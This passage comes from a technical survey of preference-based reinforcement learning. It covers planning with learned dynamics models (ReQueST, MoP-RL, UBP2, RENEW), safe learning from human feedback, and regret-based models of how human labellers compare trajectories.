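The same network can also reduce the computation needed for reinforcement learning, which normally requires a separate value model to predict the final reward. Using the coherent reward model as the value model too, without further training, cut peak memory by 27% and the time per training step by 19%. A variant with a small trainable addition saved the same memory but no time. In a comparison that used this variant, there was no significant difference in the quality of the resulting language models, as judged by another model.

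Like Hindsight PRIOR, temporally coherent reward modelling adds a squared-error term that ties the outputs for individual steps to the model's own overall score. Hindsight PRIOR divides a total among the steps, whereas the coherent model keeps a running forecast and credits each token with the change it makes to that forecast. The forecast is closer to the successor measure than Hindsight PRIOR's division is, because both satisfy a consistency rule between consecutive steps and both depend on the policy that acts afterwards. For example, the same half-finished answer is worth more if a better writer completes it.

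The closest parallel to Hindsight PRIOR in language is a 2024 method by Chan and colleagues, which divides the final score among tokens according to the reward model's attention. In Nikulkov's tests on ProcessBench, this method scored 24.7, while the same network's running forecast scored 44.9. Attention was a poor guide to where the mathematical errors were. This result may not carry over to robots, because Hindsight PRIOR takes its attention from a world model rather than the reward model. For text, a world model would have little to learn about the dynamics, because the next state is always the text so far plus the new token, and the only uncertainty is which token the writer will choose.

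## Planning and choosing questions with a learned dynamics model

A world model can predict a whole trajectory without moving the robot by using each prediction as the next input. An algorithm can show these predicted trajectories to a labeller, so that a question uses no environment steps, or search through them for the best plan under the learned reward. Both reduce the number of real steps, but they reduce the number of labels only if the predicted trajectories lead to better questions. Any errors in the world model carry over into the questions and the plans.

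### ReQueST: asking about behaviour that never happened

An agent that has never been near a trap has no recording of one to show a labeller. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, deal with this by composing the missing examples. Their algorithm, ReQueST, learns a generative model *p* of trajectories from unlabelled experience, then searches for the trajectory τ that maximises

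$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau)$$

The function *J* estimates how useful a label would be, and λ sets how realistic the trajectory has to be. ReQueST uses four versions of *J* and composes a separate question with each:

- **Uncertainty** looks for behaviour on which several reward networks disagree.
- **High predicted reward** looks for behaviour that the reward model may have overrated.
- **Low predicted reward** looks for behaviour that may be unsafe.
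- **Novelty** looks for behaviour unlike anything the labeller has seen.

The labeller marks each transition as good, unsafe or neutral, although Reddy and colleagues note that comparing two segments would also work. Once the reward model is good enough, the agent plans with it and the learned dynamics model.

In one test, an agent had to reach a goal without entering a trap. During training it started from a corner where it rarely came near the trap, but in the test it started from the opposite corner, close to the trap. Agents whose labels came from real trajectories failed 75% of the time. ReQueST's reward model correctly classified every unsafe state, and its agent never entered the trap. The high-reward questions also exposed a mistake before any agent could act on it. From a few demonstrations, the reward model had learned to reward moving up and to the right, even beyond the goal.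 The simulated user corrected this by marking those positions as neutral.

This test provides little evidence about learned dynamics, because Reddy and colleagues wrote the dynamics model by hand and set λ to zero. Each question was about a single jump from the start to any point on the map, even if the agent could not have made that jump. ReQueST's advantage also depended on testing the agent from a new starting position. When the agent started in the same corner as in training, ReQueST did no better than asking about real trajectories.

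A car-racing game provides better evidence, since ReQueST learned the dynamics from images and the training and test tracks came from the same distribution. ReQueST again did better than asking about real driving, mainly because the real trajectories were too alike and rarely left the road. Removing the low-reward questions hurt performance most. ReQueST also beat random sampling from the same world model, so choosing the questions mattered as well as generating them. It performed best when the trajectories followed the learned dynamics exactly. All the labels came from simulated users, and each result is an average of only three runs.

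### MoP-RL: questions left over from planning

ReQueST runs a separate search to compose each question, whereas MoP-RL, the method in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models*, reuses trajectories that its planner has already simulated.

1. The agent explores at random, or with a bonus for novelty, and the program trains a dynamics model on the result.
2. If there are demonstrations, the program trains a policy to imitate them and runs it inside the dynamics model with different amounts of added noise. It pretrains the reward model to prefer the less noisy runs, which takes no human labels.
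3. At each step, the planner draws a batch of action sequences, imagines where each leads and keeps those with the highest predicted reward. It draws the next batch around them, and after several rounds the agent takes the first action of the resulting plan.
4. At one random moment in each episode, the program saves some trajectories from every round. Early rounds contain almost random behaviour and late rounds contain what the reward model currently favours, so the saved set is varied.
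5. The program chooses the most informative pairs from this set, collects labels and refits the reward.

This way of planning is called the cross-entropy method. To choose pairs, MoP-RL calculates how much an answer *y* should reveal about the reward *r*:

$$I(r; y) = H(y) - \mathbb{E}_r\big[H(y \mid r)\big]$$

Like disagreement sampling, this favours pairs on which the reward networks differ. If three networks predict preference probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, the total uncertainty about the answer is 1 bit. The labeller's randomness accounts for 0.65 bits of this, so the answer is expected to provide the remaining 0.35 bits as information about the reward.

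The table compares MoP-RL without demonstrations to PEBBLE, using the same number of labels for both. The scripted teacher made no mistakes and skipped pairs that were too close.

| Task | Labels | Method | Trajectories before labelling | Trajectories during training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, from coordinates | 60 | PEBBLE | 150 | 200 | 100% success |
| | | MoP-RL | 1,000 | 30 | 100% success |
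| Maze, from images | 1,000 | PEBBLE | 5,000 | 3,300 | 0% success |
| | | MoP-RL | 2,000 | 800 | 25% success |
| Scratching an itch | 80 | PEBBLE | 150 | 100 | Reward of −46.1 |
| | | MoP-RL | 2,500 | 8 | Reward of −26.9 |

Both methods solved the first maze with 60 labels. MoP-RL needed far fewer trajectories during training, but it used 1,030 in total and PEBBLE used 350. MoP-RL would use fewer overall only if it reused the same dynamics model for several users or goals. Assuming that PEBBLE could also reuse its initial exploration, both methods would have used 1,150 trajectories after learning five goals in this maze, and MoP-RL's total would be lower from the sixth goal on.

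MoP-RL was more label-efficient on the other two tasks, where it did better with the same number of labels. However, the samples are small. A 25% success rate means 4 successes in 16 attempts, and the itch-scratching rewards are averages of four. Two demonstrations cut the training trajectories in the first maze from 30 to 18, and ten raised success in the image-based maze to 11 out of 16.

### UBP2: planning towards what is uncertain

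UBP2, a method from June 2026, starts without demonstrations or a pretrained dynamics model. It learns the dynamics and the reward together, so its early plans rely on two poor models. It therefore favours plans whose outcomes it cannot yet predict well.

It keeps an ensemble of networks for each of three things: the reward, the dynamics and the value, which is the return expected after the plan ends. For a plan of *H* steps, the score in *UBP2* is the expected value of

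$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t \big(\mu^r_t + \lambda_r \sigma^r_t + \lambda_d \sigma^d_t\big) + \gamma^H \big(\mu^q_H + \lambda_q \sigma^q_H\big)$$

Here μʳ and μ^q are the average predictions of the reward and value networks, and each σ measures how uncertain an ensemble is. The three weights λ, which the program tunes during training, turn this uncertainty into bonuses. RUNE's exploration bonus corresponds to the term with λᵣ.

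Suppose a familiar plan has a predicted return of 5 and bonuses of 0.2, while an unfamiliar one has a predicted return of 4.5 and bonuses of 1. The planner picks the unfamiliar plan because its total is higher (5.5 versus 5.2). If that plan turns out badly, the dynamics model learns from the new transitions, the bonuses shrink, and the planner goes back to the familiar plan. The bonuses therefore send the agent where its models are weak, and the agent's experience there improves those models.

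At each step, the planner refines a batch of 512 action sequences six times, looking 7 or 11 steps ahead, and executes only the first action. Planning this way is slow. When the label budget runs out, the agent stops planning and follows a policy network trained in the background.

UBP2 asks the labeller about ten-step segments that the agent has executed, not imagined trajectories, so the world model affects the questions only by guiding the agent's actions. For each candidate pair, every reward network predicts the probability that the first segment wins. The program adds the mean of these predictions to their standard deviation and asks about the pairs with the highest totals.

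The formula differs slightly from the paper's description of it as favouring segments with high reward and high uncertainty. The predicted probability depends only on the difference in predicted reward between the two segments, so two excellent segments score no higher than two terrible ones. A pair for which the three networks predict 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 scores 0.83, while a pair for which all three predict 0.95 scores 0.95, although the answer to that comparison would provide very little information. Listing the second pair in the opposite order would lower its score to 0.05. The rule nevertheless worked better than disagreement or entropy sampling on the harder tasks in the comparison, perhaps partly because UBP2 ranks candidates from the whole replay buffer together instead of choosing from one batch at a time.

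### What the regret bound assumes

*UBP2* also proves a bound on cumulative regret, which here means the total amount by which the agent's expected return falls short of the best policy's over *N* episodes. Leaving out constants, it is

$$H^3 \sqrt{N}\,\big(\Gamma_d^{3/2} + \Gamma_r^{3/2}\big) + e_N$$

Γ*_d* and Γ*ᵣ* are the most information that about *N* log *N* noisy observations could provide about the dynamics and the reward, and *e_N* is the accumulated error of the value function. If all three grow slowly enough, the total shortfall grows more slowly than *N*, and the average per episode goes to zero. If only the factor √*N* changed, four times as many episodes would double the total shortfall and halve the average.

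The theorem assumes that the dynamics and reward are modeled with Gaussian processes, which attach an error bar to every prediction, and that these error bars are valid. It also assumes that the planner always finds the highest-scoring plan, and that the uncertainty of the value function is proportional to the uncertainty in the reward and dynamics that accumulates along the way. The implementation uses ensembles of neural networks, whose error bars are not guaranteed to be valid, and an approximate search, which may miss the highest-scoring plan.

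The dynamics and the reward must also be smooth. For the Matérn kernels, a standard family of functions whose smoothness is set by a number ν, Γ grows roughly as *N*^(*d*/(2ν+*d*)), where *d* is the number of state and action dimensions. At this rate, the bound on the total grows more slowly than *N* only if ν is greater than *d*. A robot with 20 state and action dimensions would need ν above 20, while common choices are 1.5 and 2.5.

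The bound does not include the number of labels, so the theorem supports a claim about interaction efficiency rather than label efficiency. The proof assumes that the agent can observe a noisy reward instead of inferring it from comparisons, and the paper acknowledges that the role of preference learning could be more explicit. Zhan and colleagues' analysis of REGIME does count labels, but it requires the assumption of a linear reward.

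### Ten robot arm tasks

The main experiments in *UBP2* compare four methods on Meta-World, with labels from a scripted teacher. The third column of scores is for the same model-based learner without the bonuses or the question selection. Each score is a success rate in per cent, averaged over a million training steps, so early success raises the score.

| Task | Labels | UBP2 | Meta-Reward-Net | Model without optimism | RUNE |
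|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door close | 500 | 97.8 | 94.2 | 95.6 | 91.5 |
| Window close | 500 | 93.1 | 84.9 | 74.7 | 85.2 |
| Handle press | 1,000 | 93.4 | 81.5 | 90.8 | 84.5 |
| Coffee button | 1,000 | 86.2 | 87.7 | 75.3 | 90.4 |
| Faucet open | 2,000 | 89.5 | 80.1 | 83.6 | 83.1 |
| Door open | 2,000 | 70.7 | 48.2 | 61.5 | 41.7 |
| Door unlock | 2,500 | 85.8 | 65.6 | 85.2 | 56.1 |
| Sweep into | 5,000 | 36.4 | 28.3 | 1.1 | 35.5 |
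| Drawer open | 5,000 | 77.7 | 38.1 | 43.7 | 35.9 |
| Hammer | 10,000 | 29.9 | 7.5 | 14.8 | 4.6 |
| **Average** | | **76.1** | **61.6** | **62.6** | **60.8** |

UBP2 scores highest on nine of the ten tasks, and its lead over the next best method is largest on opening drawers and hammering. The methods had the same label budgets, so UBP2 used its labels more efficiently, but the table does not show how many labels it would need to match the others.

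A learned dynamics model by itself raised the average score only slightly. Without optimism, the model-based learner averaged one point more across ten tasks than Meta-Reward-Net and about two more than RUNE, neither of which plans with a model. Its average was lowered by one task, sweeping an object into a target, at which it almost completely failed. On the other nine tasks it averaged 69.5, compared with 65.3 for Meta-Reward-Net and 63.7 for RUNE.

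The researchers also removed the parts of UBP2 one at a time.

| Removed | Average success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.1 |
| Reward bonus | 75.5 |
| Value bonus | 74.3 |
| Dynamics bonus | 69.8 |
| Question selection | 69.3 |
| All four | 62.6 |

In UBP2, the dynamics bonus and the question selection matter most, while the reward bonus contributes almost nothing. Liang and colleagues, who tested bonuses without a planner, found that a reward bonus worked better than bonuses based on dynamics models. The difference makes sense because UBP2 uses its dynamics model to choose actions, so an error in that model can lead to a bad plan even if the reward is right.

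The parts interact in these comparisons. Removing the reward bonus and the dynamics bonus together gave 72.5, which is better than removing the dynamics bonus alone. Removing the value bonus lowered success at sweeping from 36.4% to 4.0% but raised success at hammering from 29.9% to 38.2%. With five runs per setting, a gap of about seven points in the average is moderate evidence that a part helps, and a gap of one or two points is very weak evidence.

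UBP2 also needs tuning. Its planning horizon was chosen separately for each task, and looking 11 steps ahead instead of 7 cut success at sweeping from 36.4% to 15.0%. A user without a true reward to check against would have trouble choosing the horizon. With camera images as input, UBP2 did better than the model-free methods on the walker but worse than them on the cheetah.

### When the plan exploits the model

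A planner picks the imagined trajectory with the highest predicted return, but that prediction can be high just because the world model is wrong about the trajectory. The harder the planner searches, the more likely it is to find such a trajectory. This failure is known as model exploitation.

*RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) uses a maze to show how imagined rollouts can mislead a labeller. In one rollout, the agent walks around a wall and reaches the goal in seven steps. In another, it passes through the wall and reaches the goal in three. A labeller asked which agent did better at the task may choose the second because it arrived sooner.

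That answer may accurately reflect what the labeller wants, but it is harmful as training data. The Bradley-Terry loss gives every step of the preferred segment the same credit, including the step into the wall. If the reward depends on the state and the action, an agent in the real maze may learn to push against the wall. Correcting the reward would not be enough, because the planner would still rely on a dynamics model that predicts the agent can pass through the wall.

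An agent that can act in the real environment will hit the wall, record what happened, and correct its model. UBP2's bonuses speed up this correction wherever its dynamics networks disagree. An agent that learns only from a fixed dataset can't correct its model this way, so offline methods usually subtract uncertainty from the predicted return instead of adding it. Suppose the route through the wall has a predicted return of 10 and an uncertainty of 6, while the route around it has a return of 7 and an uncertainty of 1. Subtracting gives scores of 4 and 6, so the agent goes around the wall. Adding would give 16 and 8, so the agent would try to go through it.

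Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use pessimism and optimism for different purposes. Their algorithm, Sim-OPRL, learns a dynamics model from recorded trajectories and asks about rollouts imagined with it. It chooses questions optimistically, to find out which of the policies that could still be the best really is. The policy it finally delivers is pessimistic and maximises

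$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat R(\tau) - u_R(\tau) - u_T(\tau)\big]$$

where *u_R* and *u_T* are the uncertainties in the reward and in the transitions. Pace and colleagues conclude that narrowing down the candidates for the best policy is more efficient than learning as much as possible about the reward, which is what MoP-RL's questions aim at.

They also prove a bound for the simpler case in which the labeller compares recorded trajectories. With *N*ₒ recorded transitions and *Nₚ* labels, the shortfall in return is at most

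$$\frac{A}{\sqrt{N_o}} + \frac{B}{\sqrt{N_p}}$$

where *A* and *B* collect the other factors, including how well the data cover the best policy. Labels shrink only the second term. If the first is 0.2, no number of labels will bring the guarantee below 0.2.

Pessimism also rules out good behaviour that is unfamiliar. *UBP2* reports a test that reversed the sign of the bonuses after training, turning them into penalties. Success at opening a drawer fell from 77.7% to 30.8%, and at pressing a coffee button from 86.2% to 51.0%. *UBP2* suggests that the uncertainty estimates may guide exploration well but measure risk poorly.

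### RENEW: asking which rollout is realistic

Bhamidipaty and colleagues propose using human comparisons to train the dynamics model instead of the reward. The labeller says which of two rollouts is more physically realistic. Most people could not demonstrate how to drive a robot through a difficult manoeuvre, but they can see at once that an object has passed through a wall.

The Bradley-Terry formula stays the same, except that the log-probability of a segment under the dynamics model takes the place of its summed reward:

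$$\ell(\sigma) = \sum_t \log \hat P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

For segments of one step, the predicted preference depends only on the ratio of the probabilities the model assigns to the two outcomes. Suppose the agent moves towards a wall, and the model assigns a probability of 0.6 to passing through and 0.2 to staying put. The predicted chance that the labeller will call staying put more realistic is 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25. If the labeller does so, the loss is 1.39, and fitting the model shifts probability from passing through to staying put.

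This works best when an action has one correct result. If a step ends in one place 60% of the time and in another 40%, a labeller who always picks the more likely outcome will push the model towards predicting that outcome with certainty.

Learning dynamics this way takes a very large number of labels. Bhamidipaty and colleagues trained world models from scratch on four small puzzle games, using a scripted teacher that knew the true transitions. The models needed about a million labels to match one trained on 1,000 observed transitions, or to clearly beat it on one sliding-tile puzzle. At four seconds per answer, that would take a person more than 1,100 hours. Each label gives at most one bit of information about the next state, whereas an observed transition shows all of it.

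RENEW makes the idea more practical by starting from a pretrained model and asking only where that model is likely to be wrong. It repeats these steps:

1. The program measures how much an ensemble of dynamics networks disagrees in each state.
2. It draws starting states in proportion to the disagreement and imagines several possible results of an action from each.
3. The labeller picks the most realistic result, which counts as a win over each of the others.
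4. The program trains the dynamics model on these comparisons and measures the disagreement again.

The table shows the percentage of transitions predicted correctly in mazes of different sizes. Pretraining used 500 transitions per network, and both kinds of further training used 1,600 labels from the scripted teacher.

| Maze | Pretrained | Labels on random states | RENEW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 83.8 | 89.7 | 96.5 |
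| 10 × 10 | 87.6 | 93.2 | 97.2 |
| 15 × 15 | 87.8 | 92.3 | 94.4 |
| 20 × 20 | 87.9 | 93.2 | 94.9 |

On 10 × 10 mazes, RENEW raised accuracy from 87.6% to 97.2%, and labels on random states achieved more than half of that gain. The benefit of choosing the states shrinks from about seven points on the smallest mazes to about two on the largest, where the confidence intervals overlap. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, 100,000 labels on random states raised the pretrained model's error from 0.038 to 0.043, while RENEW reduced it to 0.026. Bhamidipaty and colleagues suggest that the random labels overwrote correct predictions.

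The experiments measured prediction errors and uncertainty but did not test whether an agent performs better when it plans with the repaired model. A planner selects the route that the model predicts is best, so it tends to exploit any remaining errors. A 10 × 10 maze has at most 400 combinations of a cell and a move, so 97.2% accuracy could still leave about 11 wrong predictions. Just one that shows a gap in a solid wall can lead the planner to choose an impossible route. Choosing questions by disagreement will also miss an error that all the networks share.

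Collecting more real steps looks like the better remedy where it is practical. In the test from scratch, a model trained on 1,000 transitions made almost no errors on 10 × 10 mazes. RENEW is meant for cases where more data would be dangerous or impossible to collect. Nobody has yet tested it with human labellers or on anything as complex as a robot.

### Learning about danger without meeting it

Asking labellers about imagined behaviour is most attractive when the real behaviour would cause harm. For example, a labeller can judge a world model's prediction of driving off a cliff, so the agent can learn to avoid this without first doing it, as an ordinary agent would have to.

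*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma et al., 2022) tested ReQueST with hired workers instead of simulated users. The agent had to collect apples in a 3D arena without falling off the edge or, in another version, touching certain blocks. Workers first explored the arena by hand to provide data for the dynamics model. They then watched imagined clips and drew a curve for each one showing how good the behaviour was at each moment.

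Near the cliff, the method led to 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events during training than ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. The workers caused most of the remaining unsafe events while exploring. The agent ate two of the three apples on average, with some help from a hand-written bonus for eating them.

The dynamics model took 160 hours of human time and the reward feedback took 10, so halving the feedback would have saved 3% of the total. When Rahtz and colleagues discarded every recording that contained an unsafe event and retrained the models, the agent was about as safe as before, so the dynamics model did not need unsafe events in its training data.

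*Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) presents DROPJ, a method in which the labeller compares imagined segments and also gives a reason. It was tested on the car-racing game, where leaving the road counts as unsafe. A person first drives inside the world model for about five minutes, making deliberate mistakes. The program then cuts the drive into pairs of 20-step segments. The labeller says whether each segment is safe and chooses the better one only if both are.

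The reason for a preference changes the target in the Bradley-Terry loss. If only one segment is safe, its target probability is 1. If both are safe, the target for the preferred one is only 0.75. With a target of 0.75, the loss is lowest when the rewards differ by ln 3, or about 1.1. With a target of 1, the loss keeps falling as the difference grows. Differences in safety therefore tend to affect the learned reward more than differences in speed do. Kazantzidis and colleagues prove only that safety labels have a stronger effect when the model is uncertain, although they present the result as a theorem that safe behaviour takes priority. Many small rewards for speed could still add up to more than one safety penalty.

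The reasons made the car drive more cautiously. With 500 comparisons, it hardly ever touched the grass and left the road significantly less often than cars trained on plain preferences. It also drove more slowly and earned a lower return than the best of those cars. An agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward earned an even higher return, but spent about 50,000 steps on the grass while learning.

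Answers took about eight seconds each on average, and asking for reasons added less than a second to each one. The best DROPJ model needed 66 minutes of answers. ReQueST needed 3,675 labels on single transitions, which amounted to about 102 minutes of labelling, and the labeller would also have had to wait four hours while the program composed the clips. DROPJ replaced that wait with driving inside the world model.

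Wrong answers did little harm if both clips were safe. When Kazantzidis and colleagues corrupted 60% of these answers, the car lost some return but stayed on the road. When they corrupted answers about unsafe clips, DROPJ still performed reasonably well with 10% wrong but failed above 15%. Two labellers who answered the same questions disagreed on only 2% of the unsafe cases that both judged, so this level of error may be avoidable, at least in a simple game.

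The labellers spent part of their effort on clips that the world model got wrong. Both skipped 172 of the 600 questions, some because the clip showed something impossible and others because the situation was ambiguous. But the world model did not have to be very accurate. Cutting its training data from 600 recorded episodes to 25 made DROPJ only slightly worse, even though the model could then barely reproduce a bend in the road. With 10 episodes, the car could hardly drive.

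In a harder version with potholes and other cars, the labeller names the most serious problem in a clip, and each kind of problem has its own target. Lowering the target for hitting cars from 1 to 0.98 made collisions more common, as expected, but the car also hit more potholes, because collisions pushed it into them. Setting a target based only on how much the designer cares about one kind of accident can therefore make another kind more common, because the dynamics determine which accidents lead to others.

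## What people judge when they compare two trajectories

Most of the experiments so far took their labels from a program that adds up the true reward in each segment and picks the segment with the larger total. People may judge something else, such as whether the agent is making good decisions. If they do, training a reward model as if they compared summed rewards misinterprets their answers, and label savings measured with such a program may not hold for people.

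### Equal rewards, unequal decisions

A robot loses 1 point for every step until it reaches a goal five cells away. In one segment it takes two steps towards the goal, and in another it takes two steps away. Both segments have a summed reward of −2, so the usual model predicts that people will choose each half the time. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, use a similar pair and expect most readers to prefer the segment in which the robot heads for the goal.

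They call the usual assumption the partial return model, because its Bradley-Terry probability depends only on the rewards summed within each segment. Their alternative uses regret. Let *V*\*(*s*) be the return that the best possible policy would earn from state *s* onwards. If the dynamics are deterministic, a segment that runs from *s*₀ to *s*ₖ and earns *R* has a regret of

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_0) - \big(R + V^*(s_k)\big)$$

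and the probability of preferring the first segment is

$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(-(\text{regret}(\sigma^2) - \text{regret}(\sigma^1))\big)}$$

In the example, *V*\* is −5 at the start. The robot that moves towards the goal ends three cells away, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. The other robot ends seven cells away, and its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The regret model therefore predicts that people will choose the first robot 98% of the time.

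The two models can also predict opposite preferences. Suppose one car is speeding towards a brick wall but has not hit it yet, while another escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first car has the higher partial return because the scrape lowers the second car's reward, but the second car has less regret.

In a random environment, a good decision can turn out badly, so Knox and colleagues remove the effect of luck:

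$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_t \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)\big] = -\sum_t A^*(s_t, a_t)$$

*Q*\*(*s*, *a*) is the expected return from taking action *a* in state *s* and then following the best policy. The optimal advantage *A*\* is *Q*\* − *V*\*. It is zero for a best action and negative for any other. Someone who buys a lottery ticket and wins has a high partial return but also some regret, because the ticket was a bad bet.

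The models agree exactly if the dynamics are deterministic and both segments run from the same starting state to the end of an episode. The starting values are then equal, and the final values are zero because no reward can follow. Short clips from the middle of an agent's experience rarely meet these conditions.

The regret model assumes that people can recognise good decisions, which is easier on a map than in the joint movements of a robot. *SP3O* (2026) proposes a compromise that makes fewer assumptions than the regret model. It includes a version of the Q-function because a viewer can predict from a segment what will probably happen next.

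### Regret brings the dynamics into the label

The optimal value *V*\* depends on the dynamics as well as the reward. If a wall stands in front of the goal and the only way round it is behind the robot, both segments still earn −2, but moving away from the goal now has a regret of 0 and moving towards it has a regret of 4. People who judge by regret will therefore reverse their preference.

This changes the earlier Bayesian argument, which relied on labels that do not depend on the dynamics. When people judge by regret, learning the dynamics can help a learner infer the reward. Suppose a labeller prefers the robot that moves left. A learner whose dynamics model includes the wall can infer that the goal may be on the right, while one whose model lacks the wall will probably look for the goal on the left.

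But regret also weakens the case for giving actions with the same outcome the same reward. If each step in the six-cell corridor gives a reward of −1 until the robot reaches cell 6, the advantages of ending in cell 3 after starting in cells 2, 3 and 4 are 0, −1 and −2. A person who judges by regret therefore considers where the robot was before each action as well as the outcome, which Metcalf and colleagues emphasise. For REED, this raises the same difficulty as a preference about effort.

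The regret model is also harder to use, because *V*\* changes whenever the learned reward does, and computing it exactly means solving the whole task again. Knox and colleagues approximate it with successor features, which are closely related to the successor measure that FB-PbRL uses. They compute in advance how much of each reward feature each policy in a set will collect from every state. For any reward weights, they can then estimate *V*\* as the most that any of these policies would earn. The method as tested needs known features and a reward that is a weighted sum of them.

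### What fifty people chose

Knox and colleagues tested both models on people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. The task was to drive a delivery van across a 10 × 10 grid. Reaching the destination added 50 points and hitting a sheep subtracted 50, and either ended the episode. Each move subtracted 1 point on ordinary road and 2 on brick, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. Participants learned these values as sums of money and practised driving the van. Each then compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 labels from 50 participants.

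| Model | Loss on held-out labels |
|---|---|
| Always predicts 50% | 0.69 |
| Partial return | 0.62 |
| Regret | 0.57 |

The regret model described the choices better, but neither model predicted them well. The regret model's loss of 0.57 means it typically gave the observed answer a probability of about 0.57, compared with 0.54 for partial return. Some of the loss is unavoidable because participants could answer "same", and any model's loss on a tie is at least 0.69.

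Even among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people tended to prefer the segment in which the van's change of position improved its prospects more. The rank correlation was at least 0.3 in both groups of pairs that were large enough to test.

Knox and colleagues then divided the labels into smaller sets and learned a reward from each. With about 180 labels or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving. With about 18 to 90 labels, the regret model did so more often than the other. A more accurate model of the labeller can therefore also reduce the number of labels needed.

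The researchers gave the partial return model an advantage by collecting a second batch of labels solely to help it. Without those labels, it produced policies worse than random driving. On the other hand, participants had learned the exact rewards and could see the whole map, so they could judge decisions more easily than someone watching an unfamiliar robot.

Regret also has a theoretical advantage over partial return. Knox and colleagues prove that an unlimited number of labels based on regret identifies the optimal policies even if the labeller never errs, which labels based on partial return can fail to do. A segment has no regret exactly when every action in it is optimal, so knowing which segments rank highest is enough to identify the optimal policies.

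### When an advantage passes for a reward

If people judge by regret, most existing programs are fitting the wrong model. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) examine the consequences in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*. The regret model and the usual summed-reward model both add up one number per step and pass the difference between the two totals through the same logistic curve. A network trained on regret labels with the usual loss will therefore learn the optimal advantage *A*\*, which the program will then use as a reward.

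If the network learns *A*\* exactly, using it as the reward does no harm. In every state, the best actions have an advantage of 0 and all others have a negative advantage. The highest possible return is therefore 0, and a policy earns it only by taking a best action at every step. The optimal policies are the same as under the true reward.

The mistake can even speed up learning. In the corridor, the true reward is −1 for moving towards the goal, standing still or moving away, so the agent must find out through experience which action ends the costs soonest. The advantages are 0, −1 and −2, so one step is enough to tell the actions apart. Knox and colleagues call such a reward highly shaped. In a deterministic environment, the advantage is

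$$A^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + V^*(s') - V^*(s)$$

which adds the change in the agent's prospects to the immediate reward. In tests on 100 small grids, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm learned faster from an advantage function fitted to 100,000 error-free labels than from the true reward. Shaping of this kind may be one reason why agents trained on human labels sometimes beat agents trained on the true reward, as in the driving game Enduro.

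Comparisons do not determine the absolute level of the learned function, which causes problems. Suppose the network adds 1.5 to every advantage in the corridor. Moving towards the goal now earns 1.5, standing still earns 0.5 and moving away earns −0.5. Without discounting, a robot five steps from the goal can earn 7.5 by going there but an unlimited amount by standing still, so it will never finish. A robot that takes the highest-valued action at each step still goes to the goal, because the constant does not change the ranking of the actions.

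The opposite error matters in tasks that should continue indefinitely. If every loop back to the same state has a negative total, the agent will try to end the episode. Knox and colleagues compared the two ways of using the learned function in 1,080 runs on small grids. The two ways performed differently in only 75 runs, and in 73 of these the total of the best loop correctly predicted which would do better.

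One remedy is to let segments continue after an episode ends, with the agent staying in a final state that gives no reward. This sets the level of the function at the end of the task. In the tests, it moved the highest value in each state closer to zero, but not all the way. Another remedy is to skip reinforcement learning and always take the action with the highest learned advantage. This saves environment steps, but it depends on people having judged by regret, and it ties the agent's choices to the old dynamics.

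Knox and colleagues argue that these results help explain why the partial return model works well in practice even though it describes people poorly. They think the choice of model still matters, because the learned function can give the agent an arbitrary bias towards or against finishing.

### Changing how people answer

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to make people's answers fit the model instead of changing the model to fit people. They again used grid tasks and taught participants the true rewards. Some participants saw each segment's partial return or regret on the screen, others learned to calculate one of these quantities, and others only got a differently worded question. "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" was meant to make people judge by partial return, and "Which path reflects better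 decision-making?" by regret.

| Intervention | Target model | People | Did answers move towards it? | Did the learned reward improve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the quantity | Partial return | 39 | Yes | Yes |
| | Regret | 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Training | Partial return | 10 | Yes | No, it got worse |
| | Regret | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training on a different task | Partial return | 10 | Yes | Yes |
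| | Regret | 10 | No | Yes |
| Rewording the question | Partial return | 9 | Yes, slightly | Yes |
| | Regret | 9 | Not significantly | Yes |

The control groups were about the same size. Showing people the quantity is impractical because calculating it requires already having the reward. Training people is more realistic, but those who had learned to calculate regret on one task did not apply it to another. They also reported more trouble concentrating than those who had learned partial return, so the calculation may have been too tiring.

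People may not need this training. In the test with two tasks, untrained people's answers fitted the regret model better than the answers of people trained in partial return fitted the partial return model. Making labellers more consistent with a model also does not help if the model's answers contain too little information. Training people to follow partial return on a single task led to worse learned rewards, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute to the information that partial return leaves out.

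The effects of wording were less predictable in a version with tunnels that sent the van to random places. In this version, the researchers distinguished regret from a third model, the change in expected return, which also includes luck. They intended the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to move answers towards that third model, but it moved them significantly towards regret. All the experiments except the first had only nine or ten people per group, and the statistical tests compared individual labels, so a few unusual participants could have had a large influence. Rewording a question takes almost no effort, though, so it is worth testing before a large round of labelling.

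### Human labels in place of scripted ones

Christiano and colleagues compared human and scripted labels in 2017. On the simulated robots, a human label was usually worth between half a scripted label and a whole one. On most of the Atari games, 5,500 human labels worked about as well as the same number of scripted labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 3,300 scripted labels. They suggest several causes for the shortfall, including mistakes, disagreements between labellers and uneven working hours, which concentrated the labels on certain stages of training.

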